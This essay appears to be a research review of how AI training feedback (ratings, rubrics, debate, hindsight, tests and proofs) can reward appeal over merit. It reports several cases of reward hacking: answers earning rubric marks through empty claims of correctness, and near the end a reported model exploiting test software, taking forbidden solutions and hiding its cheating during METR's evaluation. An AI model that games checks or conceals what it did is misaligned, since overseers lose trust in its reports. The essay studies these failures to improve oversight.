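Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that even a system that predicts clicks perfectly can fail to give people what they want or need. She proposes direct measures of well-being, studies that follow the same people over time, and surveys that ask for considered preferences. A company could game the surveys by asking just after a funny video, and it would never hear from people who had already quit in disgust. Lerman herself thinks that some values, such as a diversity of views, require limits on what a system may optimise, because adding those values to its score won't protect them.

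Her wider claim, that this mismatch helps explain political polarisation and teenagers' poor mental health, goes beyond the evidence. She notes that researchers still debate whether social media causes the mental health problems. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram, in which changing the ranking did not significantly affect how people felt about the opposing party.

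In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to offer at least one mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. This answers much of the worry about paternalism, though the researchers admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. They would keep immediate preference as the aim for tasks such as summarising and coding. For code, that seems to rely too much on users' immediate preference, since the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment often approved programs that failed.

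One example is someone who keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous romantic signals. The answer "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be right. If the chatbot repeats it for weeks, the person can put off looking honestly at the relationship, but a rater who sees one reply at a time has no reason to mark it down.

To measure well-being, Anderson and colleagues suggest asking people days or weeks later about regret and progress towards their goals, or using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. It takes less work to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's point of view. This method would be the easiest to game, because a model could add "How might she see it?" to every reply. People's later reports are harder to game, but a model could still improve them by convincing people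 they had chosen well.

Life satisfaction also depends on many things besides a chatbot. If the new mode raised it by a twentieth of a standard deviation, a trial would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A large company could run such a trial to evaluate a product, but the company would learn almost nothing about which replies had helped.

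Asking people later has a further weakness, which is that the system may have changed what they want. Suppose a chatbot companion gradually leads someone to care less about seeing friends. A year later, that person might sincerely approve of every evening they spent with it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond by adding a condition. People should endorse the outcome when they look back, and the system should also stay within a limit on how much it changes their preferences:

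sum over time of distance(preferences with the system, preferences with a baseline) ≤ B

Here B is the total influence allowed, and a second limit caps the distance at any one moment. The baseline might be very little intervention or, for a teaching program, what a human tutor would do. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, researchers could randomly assign people to the system or the baseline and compare what they choose in the same situation.

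This measure can be gamed too. A company could pick a baseline that already influences people heavily, or the system could shift preferences that the test doesn't cover. The wording of the test also matters. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are the same.

A limit on influence can also prevent changes for the better. Someone may be glad that a chatbot persuaded them to stop smoking, and Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit addiction. A stricter rule would allow only actions at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran think this rule would often lead to inaction. They leave the limits, the baseline and the measure of distance for others to decide, so their framework doesn't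 yet determine which influences are acceptable.

All these targets depend on the state of the user's mind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes instead that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those norms. This could protect people whose interests the user's satisfaction doesn't reflect, such as the other person in a quarrel. People already expect something similar of accountants, who should please their clients but not by falsifying their accounts.

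Reviewers could check a sample of answers against the agreed norms, much as professional bodies inspect their members' work. But a model might learn to display the signs of good conduct, such as a warning on every answer, because reviewers can spot a warning more easily than unsound advice. Companies could also press for norms that their models already meet. Negotiation makes the choice of norms more legitimate, but reviewers can still mistake appeal for merit when they apply them.

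### A test for designers

To decide whether to trust a rating, a designer can often ask whether the user would still choose the same answer if they knew what the rater missed. This doesn't require settling what well-being is.

Suppose 70% of people prefer a flattering reply about a quarrel to a more critical one. The model's designer then shows the same two replies to a second, similar group, along with the other person's account of the quarrel. If about 70% still prefer the flattering reply, the designer has a good reason to keep rewarding it. If only 30% do, much of its appeal came from the first group not knowing the other person's account.

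The test works only if someone knows what the raters missed and can describe it neutrally. Sometimes information isn't enough, as with the party guest who already knows that chips are unhealthy. The designer should then ask people when the temptation isn't in front of them. Users may also knowingly prefer an answer that cheats somebody else, so a system must still follow the norms of its role even when its answer passes the test.

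Users will still make many of the same choices when they know the relevant facts. The parent can read both goldfish poems in full and still want the couplets, and one air conditioner buyer knew about the leak but still wanted a single hose.

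## How can feedback be made to follow merit?

The test for designers depends on telling people something they missed. Developers can bring such information into training by changing who judges the answers, what the judges see, or when they judge. They can also correct the scores afterwards, or have a program check the work instead of a person.

### Experts' edits

A choice between two passages reveals little about what is wrong with the rejected one, and both may be bad. An edit is more informative because it shows what a skilled writer would change. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) collected 1,282 pairs, each containing an AI-written paragraph and a version edited by a trained writer, with about eight edits per paragraph. A reward model trained on pairs from this collection learned to prefer the edited version and to predict a quality score from 1 to 10 for each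 version.

Across five collections of paired passages, the reward model picked the better passage 74.3% of the time on average. That average is a little generous because one collection paired human passages with AI passages, and a program that only detects AI writing got 100% on it. The reward model got 99.8% on that collection, and without it the average is about 68%. GPT-4o, with no special training, was right only 7.5% of the time on the same human and AI pairs, so asking a chatbot to judge prose can be much worse than guessing at random.

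The reward model predicted the choices of LMArena's visitors 51% of the time. Those votes are hard to predict, and no model in the comparison got more than 60% of them right. But the result also fits the experiments in which trained and general readers chose opposite winners. A developer who uses this reward model adopts the experts' taste, which many users don't share.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether the scores could improve new writing. They took 100 AI drafts, generated 20 edited versions of each, and kept the highest-scoring one. Nine professional writers then ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen edit and the top-scoring edit without seeing the scores. The top-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original. The writers agreed with the reward model about which of two versions was better 66% of the time.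 An individual writer agreed only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

These good results come from mild selection. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, choosing from 20 versions gives a KL divergence of about 2.0, while choosing from 60,000, as Gao and his colleagues did, gives 10. The experiment can't show whether the prose would keep improving if someone trained a model hard against the score.

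Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested the same kind of reward model against the close reading of 26 professional writers, who judged individual expressions in human and AI passages. An expression counted as creative if it made sense, fitted its context and seemed original. For each extra point on the reward model's scale, which appears to be the original 1 to 10, the odds that a writer would find an expression creative were 1.30 times as high.

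That is a small difference in absolute terms, because writers found few expressions creative. In the fitted model, a typical writer would call 1.7% of expressions creative in a passage that scores 5, and 3.6% in a passage that scores 8. The score explains about 2% of the variation in the writers' judgements. A low figure is unsurprising, because one score for a whole passage can't show which of its phrases are good. A bigger concern is that the analysis didn't account for whether a person or an AI wrote each passage. The writers called more expressions creative in the human passages, so the reward model may have predicted creativity partly by recognising human prose.

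Experts' scores can also reflect reputation. For a later version of their reward model, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors and scored them all 10, but scored all published paragraphs by writing students 7.5. Bourdieu would have objected that nobody judged those paragraphs without knowing who wrote them.

### Written rubrics

Experts are too expensive to judge every answer, but they can write down what a good answer needs and let an AI model do the marking. Such a list is called a rubric. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

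total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. A rubric might give 5 points for naming the interaction between them, 3 for listing the symptoms that need urgent attention, and 2 for advising the person to ask a pharmacist. An answer that does only the last two gets 5 points out of 10. Unlike a single overall rating, the rubric makes a pleasant answer lose points for missing the main danger.

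An AI judge may still give marks that an answer has not earned. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses "Vacuous Credit" for cases where a judge rewards empty assurances or generic safety advice although the required content is missing. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that answers similarly gained marks by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. At one stage of training, all eight of a model's answers got full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished those answers.

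Scores fell when the researchers had a judge mark such answers again with instructions to ignore bare claims of correctness. They also made the judge quote the lines that earned each mark. Quoting should catch an answer that merely promises to cover drug interactions. But if an answer describes an interaction that doesn't exist, the judge can quote that too, and needs some knowledge of pharmacology to mark it down.

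Accurate marking also can't make up for a bad rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on rubrics beat its starting version when strong AI judges used the rubric, but lost when the same kind of judges compared the answers without it. The rubric rewarded covering every point more than it penalised padding, inaccuracy and irrelevance. Its writers could add penalties for those three faults, but they would also have to anticipate others. Both comparisons relied on AI judges, so they don't establish which answers people would find more useful.

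### Critics and debates

A fault is easier to confirm than to find, so a critic who points out faults should help a rater. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues proposed a more elaborate version called debate. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Exposing the other's mistakes helps a debater win, so the judge should hear about problems that a single model would have no incentive to mention.

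*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites two studies from 2022, led by Alicia Parrish, in which debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up three later experiments in which judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When that adviser was a person, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

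Beating a dishonest adviser is a fairly low standard, and a judge may also have known the answer before the debate began. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) addresses the second problem by measuring judges' prior beliefs. About half began with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a mistaken one. Debate made people more accurate, especially when they had started out unsure. The verdicts they felt very sure of afterwards were also more reliable.

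In most settings, AI judges that were weaker than the debaters gained much less from debate than people did, and the effect ranged from a significant improvement to a decline. This matters because AI models now do much of the judging in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concludes that debate does help weak judges, using a set-up in which a critic comments on one proposed answer and the judge's verdict becomes the reward. Whether debate helps a weak AI judge therefore seems to depend on the details.

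AI judges can also do better than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), researchers gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people, then had them judge debates about disputed factual claims, including claims about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. Part of that lead may come from the AI judges having already read about well-known claims in training.

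A longer-term worry is that debate may work less well as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a study of four kinds of contest between an AI system and its overseer. For a given gap in skill, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success, but in all four the chance fell as the system became stronger. Debate can also help only if one side can point to something the judge is able to check, so a debate about the goldfish poems would only show the judge which model argued better.

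### Teaching raters what to look for

Developers can also change what raters think they are being asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle drives around a grid. Each move subtracts a point, each coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50. All participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short clips.

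The rules don't determine which clip is better. Suppose that in one clip the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and collects three coins, scoring 0. In the other, it makes three moves straight towards the goal, scoring −3, but the clip ends before it arrives. The first clip has more points, but the second shows better driving, because its vehicle will finish with more points if both are driven well from there. A reward model built on the assumption that raters count points will learn the wrong rewards if they are judging the driving.

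The researchers trained one group to count the points in each clip and another to judge how far the driving fell short of the best possible. Each group had ten people, who each judged 50 pairs. Each group's choices fitted the rule it had learned better than an untrained group's did. Changing only the wording of the question also improved the fit, but only for some rules and in some settings.

Teaching people a rule helps only if the rule is a good one. When the researchers trained reward models on people's choices, the choices of those who had learned to judge driving led to good results more often than the choices of untrained people, but the choices of those who had learned to count points led to rather poor results. When people learned a rule in one game and then judged clips from another, those who had learned to count points kept to their rule, but those who had learned to judge driving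 didn't. The researchers suspect that judging driving, the harder rule, had tired them out.

This study was small and used a game whose true scores everyone knew, but it suggests that a developer who wants accuracy should ask about accuracy and show raters how to judge it, since people asked which answer they prefer may reasonably think about something else. But training can't give raters knowledge they lack. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to check facts with a search engine, and the crowdworkers still missed most of the errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people who knew they were teaching a machine sometimes overrode their own judgement to give it the habits they thought it should have.

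### Waiting for the outcome

A shopper can't tell whether a chatbot gave good advice until he has opened the box. Ratings usually come before that, so they reward whatever makes him expect to be happy with his purchase. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, collected the feedback later. Their procedure, which they call hindsight simulation, has four steps:

1. A simulated shopper asks the chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see.
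2. The shopper buys one of them or leaves.
3. Another AI model simulates what happens next, such as the shopper discovering that a television lacks the 8K resolution he needed.
4. A judge compares two such episodes, knowing how each turned out, and the chatbot learns from the judge's choice.

The third step doesn't use the chatbot's description of the product. If the chatbot exaggerates, the shopper may believe it, but the simulated television will still have the wrong resolution, so exaggeration is no longer rewarded.

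To compare this with ordinary training, the researchers recruited 200 people and gave each a shopping task with a requirement. Half used a chatbot trained with immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with hindsight. They rated the chatbot after deciding what, if anything, to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The researchers scored each decision's usefulness as −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A product that met the requirement scored up to 1, with a lower score if a cheaper one would also have met it.

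| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The second chatbot was far more useful than the first, whose users would have done better on average to buy nothing. People liked both equally at the time, so honesty did not reduce satisfaction in this case, but a company that looked only at the first row would think the two chatbots equally good.

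The result is unusually clear because the setting is simple. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the shopper finds out at once. All the feedback used in training came from an AI judge, and real people took part only in the test. The method also depends on the simulator being accurate. A chatbot can't change the simulated outcome by lying, but if the simulator overrates a certain brand, the chatbot could learn to steer people towards it.

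Hindsight does not reveal every mistake. The people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase never found out. Other outcomes are visible but come too late. The Air Force Academy could judge its calculus teachers by their students' results in later courses, but it had to wait a year or two. A chatbot company may have replaced its model several times by then. When the target is well-being, the outcome is a person's own satisfaction, and the system may also have influenced how he judges it.

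### Correcting the scores

All of these remedies try to collect better judgements. Statistical corrections are much cheaper because they use the judgements a developer already has. One example is LMArena's style control, which works for features that someone has thought to count, such as length and headings.

Other corrections deal with differences between raters. Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer answer A and 30% strongly prefer answer B. The usual records show only who chose what, so they can make A look better even if the strong feelings outweigh the mild ones. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose also recording how long each choice takes. They rely on a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers impressions until they favour one side strongly enough. The chance of choosing A is then

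1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

where v is how much the person prefers A to B, and b is how much evidence he needs before deciding. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in another form. The new part is that people with strong preferences decide faster.

Let b be 1, and let v be 0.5 for the people who mildly prefer A and −2 for those who strongly prefer B. In this model A wins about 52% of the choices, although the average preference is −0.25, which favours B. B's supporters take only about half as long to decide, which indicates that their preference is stronger. In tests on simulated data and on a set of real decisions about money, using times as well as choices recovered the average preference, while using choices alone left an error that more data didn't remove.

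Standard preference datasets don't yet record these times. A quick choice could also mean that someone noticed one answer was longer and chose without reading either. Even a perfect estimate of the average preference would still measure appeal. The method is fairer because it gives proper weight to the people who care most, but they may care most about something other than merit.

Developers sometimes use several reward models and reward an answer only when the models agree, or according to their average score. Suppose each model's score is the sum of merit, a bias that all the models share, and quirks of its own, and that these three parts vary independently and by the same amount. A single model's scores then have a correlation of 0.58 with merit. The average of four has a correlation of 0.67, but adding more models can't raise it above 0.71, because averaging doesn't remove the shared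 bias. Several models would probably have helped the image generator that Wu and her colleagues studied, since one score favoured harsh contrast and the other favoured dark pictures. They wouldn't help with confident mistakes if every model had learned from raters who missed those mistakes.

The remaining option is to stop training before the score becomes misleading, but that point is hard to identify. *Rubric Dropout* recommends tracking the scores of two judges during training, the one that supplies the reward and a stronger one that doesn't. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the second's level off or fall, the model has started fitting the first judge's preferences rather than improving in quality. The size of the gap between the scores means little, because the stronger judge isn't always right either. Its growth matters because a fixed bias in either judge can't cause it.

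This wouldn't reveal a fault that both judges like, so it makes sense for the second judge to be a group of experts. They would need to judge only a sample. Suppose experts prefer the trained model's answers to the starting model's 60% of the time at one stage and 55% at a later one. Detecting that fall with 80% probability takes about 1,500 comparisons at each stage. The writers in Chakrabarty's study earned $10 for ranking three passages. At $10 a comparison, each stage would cost about $15,000, which is very little for a large AI company. The company should keep the experts' verdicts out of the reward, though, because once the model is trained to please these experts, the company will need a different group to check it.

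### Tests and proofs

When a program can check an answer, trainers don't need a rater or a reward model. They can test code, check answers to maths problems, and use software to verify each step of a proof. The reward is 1 if the work passes and 0 if it doesn't, however confident it sounds.

A check can still be a poor proxy for merit. In Wen's experiment, rewarding a model for passing two easy tests didn't make more of its programs correct. Writing more tests helps, but a model may find a way to pass them without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited flaws in the testing software, got hold of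 solutions it wasn't meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done.

METR wanted to find the model's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The result depended on how METR treated the attempts in which it had detected cheating:

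| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving the attempts out removed most of the evidence about some of the longest tasks. Research & Development World reports that the true value behind the 71-hour estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

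METR was testing a finished model, so this isn't evidence about what happened in its training. But if a training reward depended only on whether the tests passed, it would count every one of those successful cheats as good work and make similar ones more likely. Trainers can penalise the cheating they detect, as METR's usual rule does, but someone or something has to decide what counts as cheating and then notice it, so the process still needs the judge it was supposed to do without. If the judge misses the subtler cases, training will favour those.

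Proofs are harder to fake, because proof-checking software rejects any step that doesn't follow. But the statement being proved may leave out something important. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and its proof will be valid. The developer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. People can spot this omission quickly in a sorting program, but with hospital software they may not discover what they forgot to ask for until someone is using it.

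### Work that no program can check

An automatic check needs a description of success that a computer can apply, and a result that arrives soon enough to train on. Much valuable work lacks one or both. Chakrabarty and colleagues name writing as an example, because a computer can count the clichés in a story but cannot verify that the story is good. Whether advice about a quarrel was good depends on how two people feel months later. The merit of a research plan may not be clear for ten years, and even then nobody will know what a rejected alternative would have found. A program can confirm that a legal opinion cites real cases, but the opinion may still misjudge how a court will read them.

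Most answers contain some parts that a program can check and others that it can't. In the reply about sleeping badly, software could confirm that a cited study of caffeine exists, and perhaps that the reply reports its result correctly, but not that the plan suits someone with a new baby. Trainers could reward the accurate citation automatically and save the rater's limited time for judging the plan.

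A model with a strong reward for citations and a weak one for good advice has reason to fill its replies with studies and neglect the advice, just as Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers neglected whatever the exam left out. Trainers may have to make the reward for citations weaker than its accuracy would justify, or stop increasing it once the citations are reliable.
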